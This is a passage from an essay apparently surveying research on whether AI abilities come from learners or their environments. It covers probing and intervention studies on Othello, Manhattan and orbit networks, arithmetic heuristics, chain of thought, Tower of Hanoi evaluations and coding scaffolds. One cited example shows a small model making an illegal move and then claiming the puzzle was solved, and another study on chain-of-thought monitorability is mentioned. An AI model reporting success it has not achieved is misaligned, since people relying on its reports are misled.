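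It is less clear whether this counts as working a puzzle out. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) found that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model could solve extremely hard Sudokus yet fail one with a single empty square. It had trained only on hard puzzles, so a nearly finished grid was unfamiliar. Adding easier copies of the puzzles to the training set fixed this, which suggests that the training caused the failure, not the network's size. Ren and Liu also found that the error on an individual puzzle typically stayed flat for many steps and then dropped to zero at once, or the network settled on a wrong answer and stayed there. They call this guessing. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 96.9% when they gave the network more guesses by running altered puzzles through several versions of it.

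Rodrigues and Kang describe the same model as gradually refining a solution. But their curves average over many puzzles, and sudden jumps at different moments also look gradual when averaged. Ren and Liu also saw a smooth curve when they averaged. Still, "guessing" may be too harsh a word for a process that usually ends in the one valid arrangement of 81 digits.

Repeating the loop can also undo correct solutions. When Li and colleagues ran a Tiny Recursive Model for longer than usual on Sudoku, its accuracy peaked at 62.2% and then fell to 58.1%. After 36 further updates, the model had lost its solutions to about a fifth of the puzzles it had solved. Their own version, which learns how much of each new result to accept, kept every solution over the same stretch.

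Rodrigues and Kang also looked for representations in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. A simple classifier could read facts from the model's internal states, such as whether a row broke the Sudoku rules, with about 90% accuracy. But deleting the directions that the classifier relied on did no more damage than deleting random ones. An internal state has to be used to be a representation, and this test gives no evidence that the network uses the information the classifier found.

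### A short description and a long computation

Jolicoeur-Martineau's network has a short description length but does a lot of computation. It runs three rounds of seven updates in each of 16 steps, which makes 336 passes through the same 7 million parameters. A network with separate weights for every pass would need about 2.4 billion parameters. Its internal state is also large, with more than 80,000 numbers in y and z for a single Sudoku.

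This shouldn't be surprising for Sudoku. A programmer can write a solver in about a page that tries a digit, checks the rules and backs up when it gets stuck. That program takes far less information to describe than the network does, and it solves every puzzle if it runs for long enough. Sudoku's rules are short, and the hard part is searching for the solution. A one-pass network can't do much search, however many parameters it has, and the 27-million-parameter one in the table solved no puzzles.

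ARC is a different case, because the usual figure of 7 million parameters leaves out the codes. Jolicoeur-Martineau gave each altered copy of each puzzle its own code of 512 numbers. With 960 puzzles and 1,000 copies of each, that makes about 490 million numbers, or 70 times the size of the network that reads them. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that much of the system's capacity is in this table of codes. The table holds something specific to each puzzle that the network can't do without, but it holds no answers, so it isn't a lookup table in Block's sense.

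ARC scores are therefore weak evidence of general ability unless we know how the solver prepared. Someone who solved 45% of these puzzles on first sight would have worked out dozens of unfamiliar rules from two or three examples each. The Tiny Recursive Model reaches the same score after days of training on those examples, and it would need more training for a new puzzle. Its 7.8% score on ARC-AGI-2 suggests that this approach also has limits.

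### Is complexity a property of the system at all?

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, objects to measuring an agent's complexity at all. He argues that the length of a description depends on the language we write it in, and that without a particular language all behaviours are equally complex.

The proof is short. Suppose the world has four possible states, and a language has two words, one true in states 1, 2 and 4 and the other true in states 1, 3 and 4. A speaker has to use both words to say that the world is in state 1 or 4. If we add a word that is true in exactly those two states, one word is enough. A language with a word for every set of states can express anything in one word, including the complete policy of any agent. Differences in complexity appear only when something restricts the vocabulary,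 such as a programming language, a chip or a body. Bennett calls this an abstraction layer.

He then explains why simple theories so often predict well. He argues that a good policy is a *weak* one, which rules out as little as possible while still fitting the examples. If all tasks are equally likely, the weakest such policy is most likely to work on new cases. Engineers and natural selection favour vocabularies in which widely useful rules are short, so shortness correlates with success but doesn't cause it. In his earlier experiments, choosing weak policies over short ones raised the rate of successful generalisation by 110% to 500%.

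The puzzle networks give him some support. With 27 million parameters each, the ordinary network solved no hard Sudokus and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model solved 55%. Removing attention from the very small network made it smaller still and much better at Sudoku, but useless at mazes. Size alone predicts performance poorly here, and the fit between a network's form and the task predicts it better. But nobody has measured the weakness of these networks, so the results don't test his own explanation.

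His objection is weaker against comparisons between systems. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the choice of programming language, but changing languages shifts it by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. For ordinary languages that can be under a megabyte. At 16 bits per parameter, the Tiny Recursive Model takes up 14 megabytes and DeepSeek R1 about 1.3 million megabytes. These figures are upper limits, since either network might have a shorter description, but no change of ordinary language would close a gap of that size. Closing it would take a language with DeepSeek R1 built in as a single word, and any machine that ran that language would have to contain all of R1.

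Bennett's proof also concerns only the length of descriptions. Giving "solve this Sudoku" a one-word name doesn't reduce the search needed to solve it. He accepts that any physical system has a finite vocabulary, because a bounded region of space can hold only a finite amount of information. In a finite vocabulary, some behaviours take more words to describe than others. We can therefore call an agent simple, provided we specify the machine or language that interprets its description.

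## What has been found inside language models

### Training text as the beach

A language model looks simple if we describe the program that trains it, but complicated if we describe the resulting network. The program repeats one short rule. It has the network predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage of text, then adjusts the network's weights slightly to give the actual next token a higher probability. We can think of this program as Simon's ant and the training text as its beach, because the rule never changes and the order in the network comes from the text.

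Simon's ant could cross the beach and still be the same ant. Training leaves its track in billions of weights, and those weights are the model that people use. The inequality for the ant's path also holds for them. Up to a small constant,

K(trained model) ≤ K(training program) + K(training text) + K(random choices)

The random choices in training include the starting weights and the order of the passages. A computer usually generates them from a short seed, so they add little to the length of the model's shortest description. If that description is much longer than the training program, nearly all of the extra length must come from the text. People wrote that text while dealing with the world, so some of its structure comes from the world too.

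The learner is therefore as simple as the argument from interaction suggests. But when someone types a question, the network no longer has the training text and must answer from what it has stored. Counting the weights as part of the environment would not shorten them, just as it did not shorten the chess master's memory. The inequality also does not determine what form the stored structure takes. The weights might hold passages of text, many narrow rules, or a model of the world that the text describes.

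### Does a more complicated beach help?

In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2025) varied the learner's environment, its training data, and kept the learner the same. The data came from elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. A rule sets each cell's next value from its own value and its two neighbours' values. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so a rule is a list of eight digits, and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Under Rule 110, a cell becomes 0 if the three cells read 111, 100 or 000, and 1 otherwise. All the rules are equally short, but some make the row go blank, some repeat a pattern, some look random, and a few, including Rule 110, produce intricate structures.

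Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network on each rule, using the design of GPT-2, an early language model. They then froze everything except the input and output layers, which they trained on new tasks. Networks that had seen more complex patterns generally did better. The correlation between pattern complexity and performance on these tasks was 0.73 for easy visual puzzles, 0.39 for harder ones, 0.63 for the game of Nim and 0.44 for predicting moves in chess games between strong players. Networks trained on some of the most random-looking rules did poorly on the harder puzzles and chess, so the best training data seems to be difficult but not impossible to predict.

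The paper conjectures that "creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity", but the differences between its networks are too small to support such a broad claim. The chess networks predicted between about 18% and 20.5% of moves correctly, whichever rule they had trained on. Most networks eventually solved the puzzles almost perfectly, so the correlations for the puzzles concern how fast the networks learned.

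The networks also did more than the task required. The next row depends only on the current one, so a lookup table with eight entries would predict it perfectly. Yet the more complex the patterns a network was trained on, the more it attended to the previous ten rows (a correlation of 0.66). Zhang and colleagues think this unnecessary processing helped with the later tasks. But attention scores show only which rows a network used, and finding out what it computed from them takes finer tools.

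### Probes and interventions

At each layer, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token it reads. A *probe* is a separate, usually small program that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations. In an *intervention*, researchers change the activations while the model is running to see whether its output changes to match. For the cart with a memory switch, a person who looks at the switch and says which side the lamp was on acts as a probe. Flipping the switch in the dark and checking that the cart turns the other way is an intervention. The switch is a representation because its position both shows which side the lamp was on and controls which way the cart turns.

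The best-known use of both methods involves the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, which flips it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network saw each game only as a list of squares, with no board, colours or rules. After training, its preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. They then removed every game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data. A network trained on the rest still had an error rate of only 0.02% on ordinary games, so it can't have been looking up whole games the way Block's machine looks up conversations.

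They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, while the same kind of probe got 26.2% wrong on a network with random weights. To test whether the network used this information, they altered its activations until the probe classified one square differently, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors. No training game led to such a board, so the network must have been computing moves from its representation of the board.

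That probe was itself a small neural network. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network did not store the board in a simple form. Those probes had been trained to identify whether each disc was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, which a linear probe can read easily. They could also change the network's moves by adding a vector to its activations. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a network with one layer.

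### Why reading a fact is not enough

The Othello probes would have been much weaker evidence without the interventions. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board from activations that stored only the moves. Even when the network's weights were random, a probe got about three-quarters of the squares right from its activations.

A trained network can also hold information that it doesn't use, as the Sudoku network that Rodrigues and Kang examined seems to have done. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found signs of the same in networks trained on chess moves. An opponent that chose legal moves to confuse the board probe was not very effective at making the networks play illegal ones. Training a network together with a probe, to improve its representation of the board, hardly improved its moves. The probe's board matched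 the real one more closely than the network's moves did, which suggests that the moves depended largely on something else.

For this reason, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) counts something as a world model only if researchers can recover it from the activations and it contributes to the model's predictions. This is still a fairly weak requirement, because a full world model also needs the rules that turn one state into the next. *MetaOthello* (2026) points out that researchers who look inside networks usually use "world model" to mean only a representation of the current state, such as the position on a game board.

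### A map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as N or SW. A network trained only on shortest routes produced the shortest possible route for 97% of new pairs of places. Its turns were almost always legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time.

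The network did badly when it was forced off its own route. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. A network with an accurate map could have found a new route from wherever it ended up. Another network, trained on random walks through the city, coped much better with detours, but it often treated two routes to the same intersection as if they led to different places. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

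Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and found an accurate map after all. In one intervention, they edited the activations to change the network's record of its position to a different intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then made the correct turn from the new position. It never made that turn without the edit, and made it only 8% of the time when the edit pointed to random intersections. They also found what they call a goal compass, a pattern of activity that encodes the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant places.

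The errors occurred when the network lost track of the current intersection. It represents over 4,500 intersections with 1,600 numbers, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. On long rides that were still far from their destination, which are very rare in the training data, the signal for the current intersection weakened, and the pattern for another could become dominant and lead to an illegal turn. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides with only legal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. They also checked 146 pairs of routes to the same place, including 94 pairs that had failed Vafa and colleagues' test, and found that the network represented the correct intersection for both routes in every pair.

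This rescues the random-walk network's map, but the network that gave the best directions turns out to have a poor one.

| What Beckmann and colleagues measured | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections that a probe identifies at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where editing the position usually works | 14.9% | 94.0% |
| Streets that a probe can recover | 23.5% | 89.2% |
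| Rides completed despite hostile detours | 0.0% | 63.1% |

Vafa and colleagues were right that a network can give excellent directions without a good internal map, but their behavioural tests could not tell a bad map from a good one that the network sometimes uses incorrectly.

The difference between the networks came mostly from the routes they were trained on. Shortest routes rarely show what happens after a wrong turn, whereas random walks go everywhere. The random-walk network had about 30 times as many training routes as the one in the table, and many more parameters, but these differences alone don't explain the gap. A network of the same size as the random-walk one, trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes, had about as poor a map as the network trained on 2.9 million exact ones.

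### Orbits without gravity

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts the paths of planets has learned the law behind them. They trained a network of 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately from their shapes. But Isaac Newton's law of gravity, which says that the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², explained those shapes and answered many other questions.

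Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further, to output the force on a planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. Each of the five samples gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. The same search recovered Newton's law from the answers of a simple comparison program that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

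This test may seem unfair because a planet's positions give little information about the size of the force on it. The planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, and the simulation left out the pull between planets. To address this, Vafa and colleagues included two true force values from each test system in the extra training, which is enough to determine the masses' contribution. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Its formula was proportional to m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong, although the force does fall with distance.

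The orbit network can predict how its small world changes, so it has much of what a world model requires, but it lacks a compact law that it can apply to a new question. Vafa and colleagues think such networks develop separate heuristics for separate tasks. They also trained Othello networks further to draw the board. The boards were often wrong, yet allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. They say the networks recovered "enough of" the board to play legally.

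Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the random-walk taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns, but this network also had an accurate map. The grouping even helped, because when the network confused two such intersections, its next turn was usually still legal.

### How models do sums

Arithmetic is a good test of whether a language model has learned a general method, because we know what that method is. Levesque's point that a lookup table for sums would be impossibly large doesn't apply to small numbers. There are only about a million pairs of numbers below 1,000, so a model with billions of parameters has room for a table of their sums. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether it has one.

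In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four language models do arithmetic, the largest of which was Meta's Llama3-70B. They gave a model a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem. If the model's answer shifted toward the answer to the other problem, the component mattered. In Llama3-8B, the components they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on such prompts, and about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do the calculation.

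Most of these neurons follow narrow rules. One responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of every number in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. Each rule raises the probability of many wrong answers too, but only the right answer gets a boost from nearly all the rules that apply. If one neuron boosts 150 to 180, another boosts numbers ending in 8, and a third boosts 140 to 160, then 158 gets a boost from all three, while 148, 155 and 168 each get one from only two. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They could sort 91% of the most important neurons into types of rule that a person would recognise.

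They tested the explanation by switching off all the neurons of one type. On problems to which that type's rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and it fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons of every type relevant to a problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of unrelated neurons. When a model got a sum wrong, enough rules applied, but they promoted the right answer less strongly than when it got a sum right.

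These rules overlap, and each covers thousands of problems, so they generalise better than a lookup table. Unlike carrying digits, though, they aren't guaranteed to give the right answer. The models read a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit and may have encouraged them to rely on these rules. Nikankin and colleagues say that a model that reads separate digits might behave differently.

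In 2025, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced sums in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and found something closer to a method. To add 36 and 59, the model used two processes in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gave 95. The model used the same last-digit components in other contexts that required addition but didn't state it. The method resembles Levesque's pamphlet for adding, but it combines single-digit sums with an estimate instead of a rule for carrying, so it isn't clear that it would extend to much longer numbers.

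### Do the findings hold for larger models?

Most of the detailed evidence comes from small networks that perform a single task. Large models are harder to study because researchers rarely know the true state of the world that a model's text describes, and the companies that own the strongest models keep the weights private. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), still presents evidence both for and against world models in language models.

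In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the pattern of activity for a particular concept to the activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The models could sometimes report that something had been added and name the concept, though Lindsey stresses that this was highly unreliable. The result is still evidence that such patterns affect what a large model says.

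*AI-rithmetic* (February 2026) concludes that current models have no reliable way to add. Larger models do better but still fall well short of a simple calculator, especially beyond 50 digits, though newer models may have improved. Mistakes alone are weak evidence that a model has no general method, since a person who knows how to carry will make slips in a sum that long, and the taxi network made mistakes with a good map. Stronger evidence is that the models' errors varied with their design in peculiar ways. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that heuristics explain how models judge which of two measurements is larger, but cautions that its methods can't rule out exact calculation and that one model may do both.

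Overlapping heuristics, with a general method only in some places, would fit most of these results better than a lookup table or one complete world model. How much general structure a model learns seems to depend on what its training data required, as it did for the two taxi networks, so findings about one skill in one model are weak evidence about other skills or models.

The gap between having information and using it also appears in larger models. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that assigned new meanings to things through patterns in the text. Models with public weights often encoded the new meanings in their activations but had trouble using them, even in simple tasks. The strongest private reasoning models they tested were also unreliable, although nobody outside the companies could check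 what those models had encoded. As the title of *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* indicates, a few worked examples in the prompt can get a model to use representations it has learned in context. A model that fails a task may therefore already have the information it needs, and a different prompt may be enough for the model to use it.

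## Language models with written steps and tools

Developers can change a language model's surroundings without altering its weights. Changing the prompt is about the smallest such change, but they can also let the model write out its reasoning, run programs and keep notes. The program that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools, memory and instructions is called a *scaffold*. Van Duijn and colleagues call it a harness, and define an agentic language model as a model plus a harness. If such a system solves a problem that the model can't solve alone, it isn't obvious how much of the ability belongs to the model.

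### What writing adds

A language model produces one token at a time, and before each new token it reads everything written so far. The text is part of the model's environment because the model changes it and then takes it as input. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that reading its own output affects what a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can compute. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on all the tokens at once, so a longer input increases the amount of parallel computation but not the number of sequential stages.

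Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and someone keeps swapping two of them. The ball starts at position 3, and the swaps are 3 with 5, 1 with 2, 2 with 5, and 2 with 4. The ball moves to 5, stays there, moves to 2 and ends at 4. The game is a finite-state machine, like those that made up the layers of Brooks's robots. Storing the ball's position is easy because there are only five states, but tracking it is difficult because each step depends on the one before.

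A network can save stages by merging neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement of the cups, then merging the results again. Each round halves the list, so ten rounds handle 1,024 swaps, but a long enough list still needs more rounds than the network has layers. With four cups or fewer, a shortcut avoids this problem. Complexity theorists widely believe that no such shortcut exists for five cups, although nobody has proved it.

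A network that can write can record the ball's position after every swap (5, 5, 2, 4). For each new token it only has to look up the last position and the next swap, which takes the same few layers however long the list is. The written token does the job of an internal state. Assuming some standard conjectures, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the gain depends on the amount of writing.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What an idealised transformer can compute |
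|---|---|
| None | Problems that a fixed number of parallel stages can solve, which exclude some finite-state machines |
| About log n | At most slightly more, with no known example of a problem where it helps |
| About n | Any finite-state machine |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related proof by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues for networks that store numbers with limited precision, as real ones do. Written steps let such a network solve serial problems that would otherwise need a number of layers proportional to the problem's length.

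Writing out steps therefore increases what a language model can compute without adding weights. The page only stores information, like the corridor wall on which a simple robot records which side a lamp was on. Everything useful on the page comes from the model, so it is fairly easy to credit the model for written reasoning.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before they answered. It rates a question's difficulty by how long a person needs to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper, aids that the models did not have. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining,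 the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In 2025 a children's puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, became a prominent test of how far written reasoning can go. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on one peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player must rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. This method is short, but each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and 20 take 1,048,575.

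In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzle to models trained to reason in writing, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models had no tools and had to list every move. Claude solved five disks almost every time, but at around eight disks, which take 255 moves, the models' accuracy fell to near zero. Including the method in the prompt did not help. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches might be facing fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

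*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that Lawsen credits mostly to Claude Opus, blamed the collapse on the length of the answers. A move takes about ten tokens and the models could write at most 64,000, so a solution for 13 disks would not fit. But a solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts in a revised version that the collapse came well before the limit. He argues instead that the models cut their answers short, citing one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

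Lawsen also found a mistake in another of Apple's puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but Apple had counted these unsolvable cases as failures by the models.

Early stopping can't explain the whole collapse on Hanoi, because it would leave the list of moves unfinished, not wrong. Shojaee and colleagues report that Claude made its first wrong move on the 12-disk puzzle before move 50. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Once they removed the impossible cases from River Crossing, the same model solved puzzles with 100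 pairs.

The build-up of small errors accounts for much of the collapse. An agent that gets each move right 99% of the time, regardless of puzzle size, will solve five disks in 73% of attempts, eight disks in 8%, and ten disks about once in 30,000. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, fault the Apple paper for not comparing its results with a baseline of this kind. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) made that comparison by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled labels, so that they could not recite a familiar solution. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted a build-up of small random errors.

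A constant error rate doesn't explain all the results, though. Claude got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12, which suggests that a larger puzzle can make even the early moves harder. Some models also fail to notice errors once they have made them. *BeyondBench* (2025) reproduces an answer from Qwen3-4B, a small model, to a seven-disk puzzle that needs 127 moves, and marks move 23 as illegal because it puts disk 5 on top of disk 3. The answer continues for another 40 moves and ends with a statement that every disk has arrived.

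*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM that mostly sides with Apple, concedes that many people make mistakes on this puzzle with eight disks too. It adds that this is why we invented computers, and that Herbert Simon solved the puzzle with AI in 1957.

### Why one tool helped and another didn't

In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) gave the same models different kinds of help. The table shows how often DeepSeek-R1 solved the Tower of Hanoi in five attempts.

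| Help | 7 disks | 9 disks | 13 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A scratchpad for notes, so that it could answer in several parts | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing a program and working through it itself | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing a program that a computer then ran | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The last two rows show the difference between knowing a method and carrying it out. The model had to write code for the solution in both, but only the computer could follow that code for thousands of steps without a mistake.

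Moving the disks in a simulated environment helped much less. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time. The environment blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal move, so the models no longer had to keep track of the disks. They did worse than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They often went in circles, and with eight disks, when they returned to a position, they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain, and they did not test the long-reasoning versions of these models in the environment. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw similar loops when they had two copies of Gemini solve the puzzle in conversation.

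An environment keeps track of where the disks are, but the model still has to choose each of the 255 moves. With an interpreter, the model writes the rule once as code, and the computer computes all the moves and keeps track of the disks.

The environment contained everything an agent needs to solve the puzzle. In one known method, the player moves the smallest disk on every odd-numbered move, always one peg in the same direction around the three pegs. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. An agent with only two internal states could follow this rule and solve a puzzle of any size in Su and colleagues' environment, so the failure lay in the models' policy.

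A different scaffold can get a long solution out of models with no interpreter. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks. They gave each move to a fresh call of the model, which saw only what it needed for that move. The scaffold then took votes from repeated calls until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a call gives the right answer with probability p, and the wrong calls all agree on a single alternative, the right answer wins with probability

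1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and no voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is effectively zero. With a lead of three votes it is about 34%, and with a lead of four it is about 99%. Small models that don't reason at length were good enough. Much of the reliability comes from the scaffold, as some of the efficiency of Gode and Sunder's random traders came from the auction. The researchers also decided how to divide the task, which is a large part of the thinking in most real projects.

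Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that o4-mini's errors on the Tower of Hanoi were rare and evenly spread when it made one move per call. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of n pieces along a line in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Most of these steps were easy, but the model got a few of them wrong more than half the time, and more votes only confirmed the mistake.

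When the model's votes disagree, Pushkin and Abbé's own scaffold asks it to continue for eight steps, so that the consequences of a bad move can appear. It then combines predictions that started from different positions. With this scaffold, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 pieces a side in 76% of runs, while strict one-step calls failed beyond 11. GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, solved it with 17 a side in 80% of runs. The prompts for all these tests included the method, so the tests measured only how well the models could carry it out.

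*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) still reports a sharp collapse on long puzzles, in an evaluation that includes GPT-5 Pro. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show where those models would begin to fail without tools. This has mattered little in practice since 2025 for models that can run programs, because much weaker models could already write a program to solve the puzzles.

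### The same tool with different models

An interpreter only runs what the model writes, so its value depends on the model. Song and colleagues' results show this by comparing different models with the same interpreter. Each figure is the number of correct solutions in five attempts at the largest size they tried.

| Model, with a Python interpreter | Tower of Hanoi | Blocks World | Checkers Jumping |
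|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 5 | 5 | 0 |

All four models scored zero on all three puzzles at this size when they had to give the moves directly. Every model could write the program for Hanoi, a standard exercise for beginning programmers. For Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of coloured blocks, the models trained to reason at length wrote much better programs than their counterparts. No model wrote a correct program for Checkers Jumping.

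Song and colleagues also report four successes out of five for DeepSeek-R1 on River Crossing with seven or more pairs. They say they used Apple's boat sizes, which make those puzzles impossible, so the reported successes are probably grading errors.

Khan and colleagues compared two models on a solvable version of River Crossing, with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Both models could run Python. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a plausible but faulty rule and presented the result as a solution. o4-mini also began with a faulty plan, but it simulated the plan in Python, and when the simulation showed that the plan failed, it switched to one that worked. Without tools, o4-mini had sometimes concluded that solvable versions of the puzzle were impossible. This is one comparison on one puzzle, but it shows that a model can use a tool to check its plans as well as carry them out.

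### Coding agents

Scaffolds matter most commercially in software engineering. mini-SWE-agent, released in 2025 by the research group behind the SWE-bench benchmark, is a scaffold of about a hundred lines of code. It sends the model the task and a record of everything so far, runs the command in the model's reply, adds the output to the record and repeats. SWE-bench consists of real bug reports from open-source projects, and a system solves one if its fix passes the project's own tests.

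A year earlier, the same group had found that the design of the scaffold made a considerable difference. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo either an ordinary command line or special commands for viewing, searching and editing files. It fixed 11% of 300 bugs with the command line and 18% with the special commands. mini-SWE-agent, which has only the command line, fixed roughly a fifth of another set of 500 bugs with GPT-4o and about 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Changing the scaffold therefore gained 7 points, while changing the model gained more than 40. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of bugs differ and the gap between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 was large.

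The hundred lines also exclude the compilers, search programs and decades of other people's software that the model can use through the command line. Etzioni's softbot typed commands into an operating system too, but its builders had to write a planner and a store of beliefs for it. In mini-SWE-agent, the model does the planning, and the running record replaces the store of beliefs.

Elaborate scaffolds can even make a model perform worse. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models in simple games, each with four ways of prompting. One game was a three-disk Tower of Hanoi, scored by the number of disks that reached the goal. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, had a median score of 0.2 on its own and 1.0 when prompted to reflect on its moves and plan ahead. The largest, with 70 billion, fell from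 2.0 to 1.0 with the same prompting. Results varied widely between runs, and each combination was run only three times, but across the games the small models generally gained more from the extra prompting.

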